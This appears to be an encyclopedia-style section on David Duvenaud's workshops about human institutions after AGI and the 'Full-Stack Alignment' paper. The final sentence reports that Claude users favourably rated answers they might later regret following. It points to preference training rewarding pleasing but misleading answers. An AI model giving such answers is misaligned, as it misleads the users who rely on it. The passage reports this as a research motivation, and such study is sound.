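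### Work on institutions after AGI

Duvenaud has pursued the question about institutions through a series of workshops. The first took place on 14 July 2025, and he organised it with Nora Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit, according to Schaeffer's *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025). In *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers asked what roles people could play in a world transformed by AGI, and which good outcomes, if any, would be stable. An outcome is stable, or an equilibrium, if nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

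Two of the speakers disagreed about whether states would keep treating their citizens well. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat them badly. Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, replied with a game theory model in which two states could reach an equilibrium that preserved their citizens' welfare. The model is a counterexample to the idea that competition must harm citizens, but it does not cover competition among many states.

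Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, made the more practical suggestion of filling the internet with examples of AI systems acting on good values, so that future models would learn from them in training. That might improve the models' behaviour, but it would not give companies or governments a new reason to serve people.

In *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to survive after AGI, and that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He also wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* quotes his worry that the event might make it look as if experts had the situation under control.

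The second workshop was in San Diego on 3 December 2025. According to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, it was about what the world might look like after AGI and what people should do about it now. The organisers planned the third for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. They wanted to know which assumptions about civilisation AGI would break and how people could prepare to fix them, according to its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*. The programme included a talk by David Krueger on how a pause in AGI development might work.

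At the first workshop, Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute presented ideas from "Full-Stack Alignment", a 2025 paper by Duvenaud and 32 others on how to align AI together with the institutions that develop and use it. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would describe what people care about in more detail and with more structure than current methods do. Developers now mostly rely on written instructions or on records of which answers people prefer. Those preferences can mislead, since Claude users favorably rated many answers that they might later regret following.
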